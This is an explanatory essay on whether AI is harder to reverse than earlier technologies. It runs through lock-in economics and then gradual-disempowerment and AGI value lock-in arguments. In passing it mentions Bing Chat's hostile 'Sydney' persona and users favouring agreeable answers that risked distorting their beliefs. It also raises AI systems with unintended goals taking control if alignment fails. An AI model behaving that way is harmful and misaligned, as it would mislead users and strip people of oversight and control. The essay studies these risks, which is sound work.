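# Is AI harder to embed or reverse than earlier technologies, and what does that mean for long-term control?

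## What it means for a technology to be embedded, entrenched or locked in

A technology becomes entrenched when it grows hard to change or give up because a society relies on it. Economists and historians have traced this in railways, typewriters, power stations and video recorders. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work such as writing, programming and analysis that once needed a person, may also become entrenched. If AI proves harder to undo than earlier technologies, choices that people make in its first years may bind those who come later, including choices about who holds power and which moral views survive.

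Embedding means building a technology into institutions, work and law on terms the society chose. Civil aviation was embedded well. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes an industry that built several layers of safety into its equipment, procedures and training, shared lessons from experience among operators, and saw fatal accidents decline over decades. Entrenchment means that a technology, an institution or a belief becomes harder to change or remove over time, which can happen without a plan. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David wrote that the system of typewriters, typists and typing schools that grew up in the late nineteenth century was "nobody's design", yet its keyboard is still in use. A technology can therefore become entrenched even when a society fails to embed it.

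Path dependence means that outcomes depend on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. The economic historian Douglas Puffert writes in the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* (2008) that explaining such an outcome requires looking at history, because choices that people made for temporary reasons can persist after those reasons are gone. In a simple example from probability theory, an urn holds one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends heavily on the first few draws. David used a stronger version, in which returns keep increasing without limit and one colour ends up making up practically all of the balls.

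Technological lock-in is a narrower idea. A technology is locked in when no single adopter would gain by leaving it, even if all would gain by leaving together. The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. They use both at first, but once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everybody else follows. After that, a small payment to individual drivers to change sides would achieve nothing. Lock-in in this sense can last a long time but need not be permanent. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, describes it as entry into a "trapping region", which a system leaves only when an outside shock changes the incentives. Microwave transmission was such a shock for American telecommunications in the 1950s.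 It undermined the regulatory regime of the time, and the break-up of the telephone company AT&T eventually followed.

### Four things that can lock in

A claim about lock-in is incomplete unless it specifies what is locked in. The most familiar case is a product. In *Increasing Returns*, Arthur cites Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over Yahoo as cases where an early advantage brought further advantage. Forecasts of product lock-in can be badly wrong. The European Commission predicted that Microsoft's Media Player would dominate its rivals, but Spulber (2008), a critic of lock-in theory, points out that this did not happen.

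A technology can become locked in even as the products that use it are replaced. According to Arthur, petrol engines took the lead over steam in American cars between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day. After that, buyers could change their make of car every few years and still drive on petrol. Similarly, an office that can switch from one company's AI model to another's in an afternoon may still be unable to do its work with no model at all, so easy switching between suppliers is weak evidence of how much the office depends on AI.

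A distribution of power is locked in when those who hold an advantage can block the changes that would remove it. This kind of lock-in can survive a complete change of equipment. Value lock-in is a lasting and sharp narrowing of the values that powerful actors are likely to hold. Puffert expects path dependence in institutions to resemble path dependence in technology, because both rest on the benefit of sharing a practice, which then becomes hard to change. That reasoning fits rules and conventions fairly well but moral beliefs less well, since a person does not obviously gain from a moral conviction just because the neighbours share it, so evidence about keyboards or search engines cannot settle what will happen to values.

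### Collingridge's dilemma

In a 1980 book, David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known statement of why timing matters. He argued, in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), that people can control a technology early in its life but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

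The dilemma's two halves have different causes. Early ignorance is unavoidable because nobody can observe how a technology works at scale until it is widely used. Later, the technology is hard to change because it is entrenched. People and institutions have adjusted their behaviour to it, and some firms and users have an interest in its survival. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for what it takes to remedy a mistaken decision. He expected this cost to be high for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure, and he favoured decisions that remain easy to correct.

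He also described how an industry's forecasts of growth can help cause that growth. Energy planners who fear a shortage assume high growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks sound. Building more large stations then seems safer than spending on smaller plants or efficiency. Competition between firms or countries adds to the difficulty, because rivals who all assume the same future compete to reach it sooner and stop exploring alternatives.

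Societies have controlled technologies that were already in wide use, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that control is impossible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of experience and finds that regulation usually arrived late but did arrive. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. In the United States, estimated yearly deaths from respiratory illness due to coal-fired electricity fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. In such cases regulators already understood how the harm occurred, even where the machine was new, because combustion fumes behave in known ways whatever produces them. Society kept the cars and power stations but changed the rules for using them, which suggests that an entrenched technology may be correctable even when it can't be removed.

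The same article lists the kinds of risk that have gone worse: those with newly identified causes, those that depend on how people and politics respond to an innovation, and those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". AI is more like the last two kinds than like the successes.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Collingridge described how technologies become harder to control, but he didn't give a mechanism precise enough to calculate with. Arthur supplied one, first in the 1983 paper and then in a much-cited article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). His central assumption is increasing returns to adoption, which means that each new adopter makes the technology more valuable to the next one. This can happen because makers learn from experience and improve the design, or because users benefit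 from sharing a network with other users.

Two technologies, A and B, compete. Adopters arrive one at a time, choose whichever pays them more at that moment, and keep it. Half of them are of a type called R, who have a natural preference for A, and half are of a type called S, who prefer B. The order of arrival is random. Write *a* for the number of people who have already adopted A, and *b* for the number who have adopted B. In the version with numbers that Puffert uses, the payoffs are:

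| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + *a*/10 | 8 + *b*/10 |
| S-type | 8 + *a*/10 | 10 + *b*/10 |

The first R-type to arrive takes A, for a payoff of 10 against 8, and the first S-type takes B. As long as the two technologies stay close, everyone follows their own taste. An S-type will go against that taste when A pays more:

8 + *a*/10 > 10 + *b*/10, which simplifies to *a* − *b* > 20.

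Suppose A has 45 adopters and B has 24, a lead of 21. An S-type now gets 12.5 from A and 12.4 from B, and so chooses A. R-types were already choosing A, so from this point every newcomer picks A and adds to its lead. Likewise, if B leads by more than 20, every newcomer picks B. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online note on the mathematics, derives the general threshold as the strength of the S-types' natural preference (here 2) divided by the gain from each earlier adoption (here 0.1).

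Until one technology's lead reaches the threshold, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. This is a random walk, and it is certain to reach one of the two thresholds eventually. With these numbers, that takes a little over 400 adoptions on average. A technology that has pulled ahead by 10 goes on to win about three times in four. Because the two technologies are equally good and have equally many natural supporters, the winner depends on the chance order in which adopters arrive and cannot be predicted from the payoffs alone.

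Returns can also fall as more people adopt a technology. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive once builders have used up the best dam sites. An early lead then corrects itself, and in Arthur's model the two technologies end up sharing the market equally. The same holds if returns do not change with adoption. Whether early accidents have lasting effects therefore depends on whether returns rise with adoption, which has to be established for each technology.

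In this first version of the model no one need regret the result, because neither technology is better overall. Arthur's second table removes that comfort. All adopters now have the same tastes, and B improves three times as fast as A but starts from a lower point:

| Earlier adoptions of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
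| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 25 | 31 |

The first adopter compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and chooses A. The second faces a slightly higher payoff from A and the same payoff from B, so also chooses A, as does everyone after that. Each person chooses sensibly given the payoffs they face. But if each payoff holds for ten adopters in a row, a hundred people who choose A receive 1,450 in total, when they would have received 1,750 if they had all chosen B.

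The second table also gives a measure of entrenchment. To establish B at the outset, a backer would have to pay the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each to make up B's shortfall. That comes to 90, after which B would match A without a subsidy. If the backer waits until ninety people have adopted A, newcomers can get 19 from A, and the cost of making B match it rises to 450. A small subsidy at that stage changes nobody's choice. This is why Arthur held that standard taxes and subsidies have little effect on a market that has already locked in.

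### David's three conditions and the railway gauge

Real technologies come in systems, unlike the unconnected alternatives that adopters choose between in Arthur's model. In his 1985 paper, David identified three features of such systems that together produce lock-in. The parts are technically interrelated, so each is useful only with others that match it. Economies of scale make the whole system cheaper or better for each user as it spreads. And investment is hard to undo, so users who move to an alternative face switching costs in money, time or lost skill.

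Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is an example of all three. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. The British engineer George Stephenson had worked with this gauge on a horse-drawn coal tramway near Newcastle, and he used it again on the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. Engineers have mostly preferred a broader gauge. Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and Puffert thinks the later history of gauge might have been very different if they had won.

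The gauge has outlasted all the gauge-specific equipment of that period, so the equipment's durability alone cannot explain why it persists. A railway almost never replaces its carriages and rails at the same time, so new carriages must fit the existing rails, and new rails must fit the existing carriages. Each line also gains from sharing a gauge with its neighbours, because trains can run straight through. New lines therefore nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, whatever their engineers preferred. Conversion is expensive and brings a railway little benefit unless its neighbours convert too. Spain still has its own gauge, and according to Puffert, an estimated cost of 5 billion US dollars has ruled out a change even as the country's trade with the rest of Europe has grown.

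Railways also show that lock-in varies in degree. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, but it moved quickly to a common standard once demand for long-distance traffic grew and companies began to cooperate. Australia and India took more than a century to make substantial progress. The difference depended largely on how big each region's network had become before anyone saw the value of a common gauge. In every country that resolved its mix of gauges, one of the earliest became the standard.

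David's own example was the QWERTY keyboard. The inventor Christopher Sholes arranged the keys to stop the typebars of an early machine from jamming, and Remington put the machine on the market in the 1870s. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 such machines in the United States, and better mechanisms were already removing the reason for the layout. But when teachers began to teach touch typing, they taught it first on QWERTY. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. By the mid-1890s it was cheap to change a keyboard but not to retrain typists, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. Human skill held the system in place because it had become the most expensive component to replace. This is a reason to look at which skills people learn and stop learning because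 of AI, as well as at data centres and contracts.

### Would people leave a mistake uncorrected?

Economists soon noticed a weakness in Arthur's second table. If B is worth so much more, somebody could make money by getting people to use it. Liebowitz and Margolis developed this into a general objection in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). The owner of B can sell below cost to the first users and recover the loss from later ones. With the figures above, spending 90 would bring a gain of 300 across a hundred adopters. Buyers who can see where a technology is heading will also take that into account. A bad outcome can therefore persist only if somebody sees the better choice but fails to profit from it, while adopters know only their own immediate payoff. Liebowitz and Margolis consider that combination rare.

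Liebowitz and Margolis sort path dependence into three degrees. In the first, history affects the outcome but leaves nobody worse off. In the second, people regret choices that were sound given what they knew. In the third, people do not take a better, feasible option that was known or is known now. Only the third is a correctable mistake, and Liebowitz and Margolis could find no convincing example of it. Their main case study is the contest between the home video formats Betamax and VHS. Sony's Betamax reached the American market about two years before VHS and still lost, mainly because VHS tapes recorded for longer. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had switched to VHS. This case suggests that an early lead does not protect a product that buyers like less.

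David's account of the QWERTY keyboard relied on wartime US Navy experiments, which suggested that retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout would pay for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments were dubious, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent. Puffert, who defends the theory, concedes that switching would probably cost more than it is worth, but cites an ergonomics expert's estimate that QWERTY is about ten percent less efficient. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and finds that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. The keyboard is still reasonable evidence that a choice can outlast the machine it was made for, though it is weak evidence that lock-in wastes a great deal.

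David answered the wider objection by arguing that the third degree is close to empty by definition, because if everyone would be better off after paying the full cost of switching, they would already have switched. The important questions for a society are how large that cost is and whether a different choice at the start would have avoided it. Puffert adds that buyers and suppliers of a new technology do not know the payoffs in advance, and may settle on A because they expect it to stay ahead. For example, Remington's engineers did not foresee touch typing, and neither video consortium anticipated how important film rental would become. The designers of the standard nuclear reactor adapted it from submarines and hurried it into civilian use during the Cold War, for reasons of prestige, before anyone had developed the alternatives to the same level.

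A technology can stay locked in even when people recognise the mistake, because those who would gain from correcting it lack the authority to do so. British railways ran undersized coal wagons well into the twentieth century, although critics had mocked them since at least 1915. The historian Peter Scott, whose work Puffert reports, estimated that larger wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But collieries owned many of the wagons, nineteenth-century rules protected the owners' rights, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. They disappeared only after the state had nationalised the railways and the coal mines.

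On balance, Liebowitz and Margolis are more convincing about products with owners, and David and Puffert are more convincing about systems that no one owns. Both cases apply to AI. Companies that sell AI models have a strong incentive to undercut a dominant rival, and customers who know of a better model can say so. The market remedy for lock-in is weakest for AI as a whole, where the worry is greatest, because the alternative is a mixture of human skill, older procedures and staff who know how to run them. No firm owns that mixture or stands to profit from keeping it going at a loss.

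### Where views of AI part

Some writers expect societies to gradually lose the ability to do without AI. Others expect advanced AI to make institutions and values permanent. A third group regards AI as an ordinary technology that institutions will absorb slowly. Much of their disagreement is about four questions.

One question is whether AI is self-reinforcing to a greater degree, and for longer, than earlier technologies. A technology is self-reinforcing when its use leads to more use, as happened with railways and the internet. Arthur noted that rival technologies can go on sharing a market if the gains from adoption level off, so the point at which AI's gains level off matters as much as how fast they rise at first. Another question is how disruptive withdrawal would be, meaning taking a technology out of use after people or institutions have come to rely on it. That depends on what they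 have given up in the meantime.

Writers also disagree about whether AI might hold existing moral views in place or unsettle them, and the economics of adoption gives little help in answering this. That leaves long-term control, which is people's lasting ability to notice that a course is wrong and change it. Collingridge assumed that as people lost the power to change a technology, they would at least learn more about its effects. With AI, both the knowledge and the power may come to depend on the systems people are trying to correct.

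## The view that societies will gradually lose the ability to do without AI

AI could cause people to lose the means of making institutions act on their wishes at all, an obstacle to change that Arthur's model does not contain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument at length. Its title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. The paper argues that this could happen without any sudden jump in what AI can do, and that it could become permanent.

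People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them implicitly, because institutions cannot run without human work and cooperation. A government that needs skilled taxpayers, for example, has a reason to fund schools whether or not anyone campaigns for them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit influence may matter more than elections do, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

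Proponents of this view acknowledge that states have seized property, revoked rights and carried out genocide. But even the worst regimes needed people to run them, which gave those people some influence, and regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove this limit on regimes by reducing their need for people.

### The economy, culture and the state

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the United States economy, and around 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. Firms produce what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get that money by doing work that firms need. If AI does the work instead, people lose their wages and, unless someone redistributes the income, their influence as consumers over what firms produce.

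Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to push firms towards relying on AI. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision will be slower than a rival that does not. Training a person takes years, whereas copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, which have few equivalents for AI. Once workers and firms expect AI to take over a task, they invest less in learning to do it, so human ability can decline before the AI is ready. This loss of skill would make AI hard to remove, unlike David's keyboard, which stayed in use because typists had already learned it.

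The result could be mild or severe. In the mild version, called relative disempowerment, people grow richer through share ownership or a basic income, but markets serve human preferences less and less, and economic growth would hide the change. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford basic goods even though the economy looks wealthy.

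Their argument about culture has the same structure. Beliefs, practices and art have always depended on people to pass them on, so an idea that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with that community, which gave some imperfect protection against harmful ideas. If AI systems write, select and circulate most material, a harmful idea could keep spreading even after ruining the communities that held it. Whether AI would also change or freeze people's moral beliefs is a separate question.

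Proponents of this view cite the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing Chat produced in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now draw similar behaviour from Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. This is slight evidence for a culture that runs without people, since Sydney spread mostly through people who found it interesting. AI companies now usually adjust their products to keep the character from appearing, which is a small case of successful correction.

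States have depended on people for taxes, military service and administration. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed rulers towards more inclusive and responsive institutions. A government that recruits its police and soldiers from the population must avoid antagonising it, and the recruits can refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints. If AI also drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might not be able to understand or contest it without their own AI system.

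The best real-world comparison for this view is with rentier states, whose governments get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources. These governments depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. But they still need human soldiers and officials, so the comparison tests only the claim about taxation. No government has yet been able to do without people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials all at once.

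### How losses in one area weaken correction in the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the economy stops serving people, public opinion might not push the state to step in, and the state might not act, because institutions can influence one another for harm as easily as for good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI would have growing funds for similar campaigns, and successful campaigns would bring them more money.

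A remedy can also move the problem somewhere else. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens then depend for their living on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read and watch. Both remedies work only while the government still answers to the public.

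Redistribution could still help. Public pensions show that people who receive money from the state can become hard for governments to ignore. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes the welfare state in rich countries as unaffordable in its present form but politically impossible to dismantle. A basic income introduced early might gain the same protection, but that protection would depend on votes and the threat of unrest, the kinds of influence that would weaken if the argument is right.

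Kulveit and colleagues think AI differs from earlier automation because it can take over a wider range of tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do and why, and AI can increasingly do that part too. Weavers and clerks whose tasks disappeared could move to work that machines could not do. The printing press and the video camera changed how culture spread, but people still made it. The paper's conclusion depends heavily on AI being able to replace people across this wider range, because if a large body of necessary work stays with people, their implicit influence will shrink but won't vanish.

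This process could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A firm automates to cut costs, a government automates to keep up with a rival, and a lonely person prefers an AI companion. "Gradual Disempowerment" therefore argues that methods for making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions are not enough. It also argues that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, although people can still intervene.

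### Accumulating harms and broken bargains

In this account, institutions may keep working smoothly while serving people less. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) instead proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller harms build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Even a modest event could be enough if little resilience remains. By contrast, most writing on AI catastrophe focuses on a single decisive event, such as a very capable system seizing control.

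On lock-in, her work gives a reason to distrust calm periods, since a society may appear to cope well with AI only because nothing has tested its ability to recover. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, develops a similar idea, in which harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment interact and do more damage together than they would separately. Bales assumes that power stays divided among many human institutions and that change remains slow enough for people to follow, so the argument doesn't depend on a runaway AI. But Bales aims only to show that such a crisis is plausible, and deliberately leaves aside benefits, such as AI that strengthens cyber defence more than attack, so the paper can't establish how large the overall risk is.

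Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, asks who would still have a reason to keep the bargains on which modern societies rest. European elites gave up wealth and power to democratic states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they needed healthy, educated workers and feared unrest, which endangered their safety and stopped production. AI could reduce both their need for workers and their fear of unrest. Past elites, including feudal lords, depended on the people who worked for them, but the owners of advanced AI and robots might not. This could also concentrate power among very few people.

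Carvalho illustrates the consequences for taxation with a family that owns a car factory. Today the factory sells cars, and the family spends the profits on food, clothing and staff, so the state can tax the company, the wages and the purchases. If the family converts the factory to make robots that grow its food and run its household, most of those transactions disappear, leaving little to tax. The country's measured output could then fall while its richest households live as well as before.

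The same essay gives two reasons why governments are unlikely to slow AI down even if they see the danger. The United States and China are competing, and rich countries have made promises they can keep only if their economies grow. The United States Treasury puts the government's unfunded obligations over the next 75 years at 79.5 trillion dollars. The growth rate of American labour productivity is 62 percent lower than it was from 1995 to 2005. If governments are counting on AI for growth, they in a sense depend on it before it has delivered any. Collingridge's energy planners were in a similar position, because they built for growth that had not yet happened.

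Carvalho also expects human ability to fall as people compete with AI. Suppose an AI program improves from beating half of human programmers to beating 85 percent of them. Some students then decide that learning to program is not worth the effort. The next group of programmers is weaker, so the same program might beat 95 percent of them. Firms use it more, and even fewer students learn to program. Young people also learn skills and work habits from one another, so the decline could spread beyond the students who first gave up.

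In this way, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, could arrive partly because people had become worse at those tasks. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case, and cites evidence that AI currently makes people more productive in customer support, diagnostic medicine and software development. Skills could still decline later, because a worker who already has a skill may benefit from AI while a student sees less reason to learn it.

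### Why people might keep delegating as quality falls

If dependence on AI made work worse, people might be expected to notice and stop. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, gives a model in which they carry on. It adapts Arthur's payoffs to the choice between handing work to AI with little checking and doing it with care. The payoff from delegating is

*P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

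where *n* is the number of people who delegate, *P*(*n*) is the quality of the work they get, *C* is the effort it costs them, and *r* is the gain from each other person who works in the same way. The new element is that quality eventually falls with adoption, because errors pass from one piece of work to the next and people lose the ability to spot them.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from a study. Payoff is quality divided by effort. Unaided work has a quality of 0.9 and takes 3 units of effort, so its payoff is 0.3. Delegated work takes 1 unit of effort, so its payoff equals its quality, which is 0.8 while few people delegate and 0.5 once most do. Because 0.5 is still well above 0.3, each person keeps delegating, although the work is now much worse than it was when everyone did it unaided. Nobody would return to unaided work until delegated quality fell below 0.3,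 or below 0.1 if doing as others do added 0.2 to the payoff of delegating.

Hila calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. The numbers so far do not produce one, because people who all delegate get 0.5 each and people who all work unaided get only 0.3. They have lost quality but saved more than enough effort to make up for it. A dilemma appears if people also rely on one another's work, as patients and clients do. Suppose, as an addition to Hila's formula, that each person's payoff also includes the average quality of everyone else's work, and leave out the gain from fitting in:

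| | Nearly everyone else works unaided | Nearly everyone else delegates |
|---|---|---|
| One person works unaided | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| One person delegates | 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

Delegating now leaves each person better off whatever others do, but if everyone delegates, each gets 1.0 instead of the 1.2 they could have had. How serious this trap is depends on how much people rely on unchecked work and whether the person who delegates bears the consequences of mistakes.

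Hila describes two better outcomes. A lasting minority who insist on checking may stop everyone else from delegating completely, or institutions may require disclosure and audits and punish careless work. The table gives an idea of how strong such rules would need to be. When nearly everyone delegates, a penalty just above 0.2 would persuade the first people to go back to unaided work. As others followed, the quality of delegated work would recover and delegating would become more tempting, so the penalty would have to be above 0.5 to keep everyone from returning to it. A rule that seems to be working could therefore fail if its penalty was only large enough for the start.

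The model is not based on data, and it leaves out improvement in AI. If AI systems improve faster than people lose the ability to check them, quality need not fall. Delegating would then be a sound choice for both the individual and the group, but the group would still become less able to work without AI. So a society can become dependent on AI without making a mistake that its members would want to correct at the time.

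### Does the argument leave out resistance?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would let all this happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios both include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process, such as social conflict, organised opposition and a backlash against AI. The scenarios therefore depict people as passive while their society slides towards disaster.

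Jedlička points out that people react to what they believe about a technology as well as to its actual effects. A rumour that a bank is failing can bring the bank down, and fear of AI could likewise change its course before the feared systems exist, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters have struck for rules on AI use. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the machine-breakers. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

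Kulveit and colleagues' paper came out more than a year before this criticism but partly answers it. They argue that if people noticed the process and tried to coordinate to stop it, the institutions they would use are under the same pressures. A state with advanced AI might also predict unrest and suppress it before it had any effect. They propose some forms of resistance, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue. But they expect firms to look for ways around any rule that costs them a lot, and countries that accept such limits may fall behind countries that do not. They therefore treat most limits on AI's influence as temporary.

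Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects. The welfare state is a better example of successful popular pressure, though it took a threat of revolution to create it. On Carvalho's account, that threat worked because production could not continue without the people making the threat. The precedent shows that societies can correct the course of a technological revolution, but they might be less able to do so if AI makes production less dependent on workers.

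The timing of resistance therefore matters a great deal. While employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers and soldiers, people can press their demands by withholding their labor, taxes or military service. They may be just as angry after AI has taken over those roles, but have much less to bargain with. Jedlička acknowledges that the gradual scenario could hold for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. The criticism is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as the default future, but it gives less reason to think that resistance would succeed, particularly if it came late.

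### Attempts to measure disempowerment

If timing matters this much, people would need to detect a loss of influence before it went too far. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. None of these would be enough to show that a loss was permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of regaining it. A society could depend heavily on AI and not meet this test because it still had a realistic way to regain influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the decline may be too subtle to notice before people have given up their authority and, in discussing military systems,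 calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

Researchers have begun to build such definitions for individuals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes an index for a person who takes advice from an AI system. The index takes what the person could have achieved without the adviser and subtracts what they can now expect to achieve, judging both by the person's original goals. A positive result means that the relationship has left the person worse off by those goals. The index is theoretical so far, and it sets aside cases where the adviser changes the person's goals.

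The largest study of actual use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that were not their own, or act against their own values. They don't count every lost skill as disempowerment. By their definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation has lost nothing that matters.

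The most common severe problem, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in personal matters such as relationships, where some users asked for complete romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The cause is unknown, but a change in who chose to leave ratings could explain it.

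These figures cover single conversations and mostly measure the potential for harm, so they cannot show whether people are losing influence over the economy or the state. Sharma and colleagues suggest that competition might connect the two, with teams of people and AI competing against people working alone before AI competes with people directly. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their members' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing it.

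Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They may simply have liked an agreeable answer, and some who sent messages that the AI had drafted later regretted it. But the kind of backlash Jedlička expects depends on people feeling that AI has taken something from them, and most of these users did not feel that way when they rated the conversations.

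## The view that advanced AI could make institutions and values permanent

Somebody could also use AI to deliberately stop people from changing course. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The values could be almost anything, and the paper's examples include making all future decisions democratically, enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction, honouring a particular religion, and always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted.

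They argue only that this is feasible, and mostly leave aside how likely it is. They acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change. They also don't assume that permanence would be bad, since a society might want to secure basic human rights for good. The argument doesn't require AI more capable than AGI, although developers might need more time after inventing AGI to make it stable.

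By their definition, value lock-in is global once all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before and are very unlikely to adopt values outside that set. It need not last forever, but it must last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how good the long-run future is.

Adopters in Arthur's model keep one another from switching, whereas the rulers of a society with locked-in values may be able to change those values but never want to. Finnveden and colleagues therefore reject an older definition of lock-in, under which key features of a civilisation are almost impossible to change. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze someone's current opinions from the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and is still open to argument.

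### How confident the authors are in each step

| Step | Claim | Confidence of Finnveden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Storing values | AGI could preserve detailed values without loss | Solid |
| Aligning AI | Developers could build AGI that pursues those values | Likely with enough time and effort, but less certain |
| Preventing drift | The institution could stop those values from shifting as its AI systems learn | More likely than not |
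| Preventing disruption | An institution that already dominated the world could defend itself | Solid, except against alien civilisations |

They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because one willing to give up economic growth and new technology could avoid most of what makes values change. Leaving aliens aside, they also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

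The second step depends on alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended. Nobody has solved alignment, but Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version. The AI would not have to be smarter than people. It could be slow and expensive to check, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. Its values would only have to be close to those of its makers, who might prefer a slightly inaccurate copy to handing power to many future generations with their own views. If alignment failed completely, AI systems with unintended goals might take control, so ordinary human politics would probably not continue.

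### Four causes of political change that AGI might remove

Finnveden and colleagues ask what has ended or changed governments in the past, and whether the same causes would still operate after AGI. They discuss four causes and don't claim that the list is complete.

Foreign intervention is one threat to a lasting regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before it lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime without fighting. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, but AGI would not create one by itself. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a world government has been technically possible for only a short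 time, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future.

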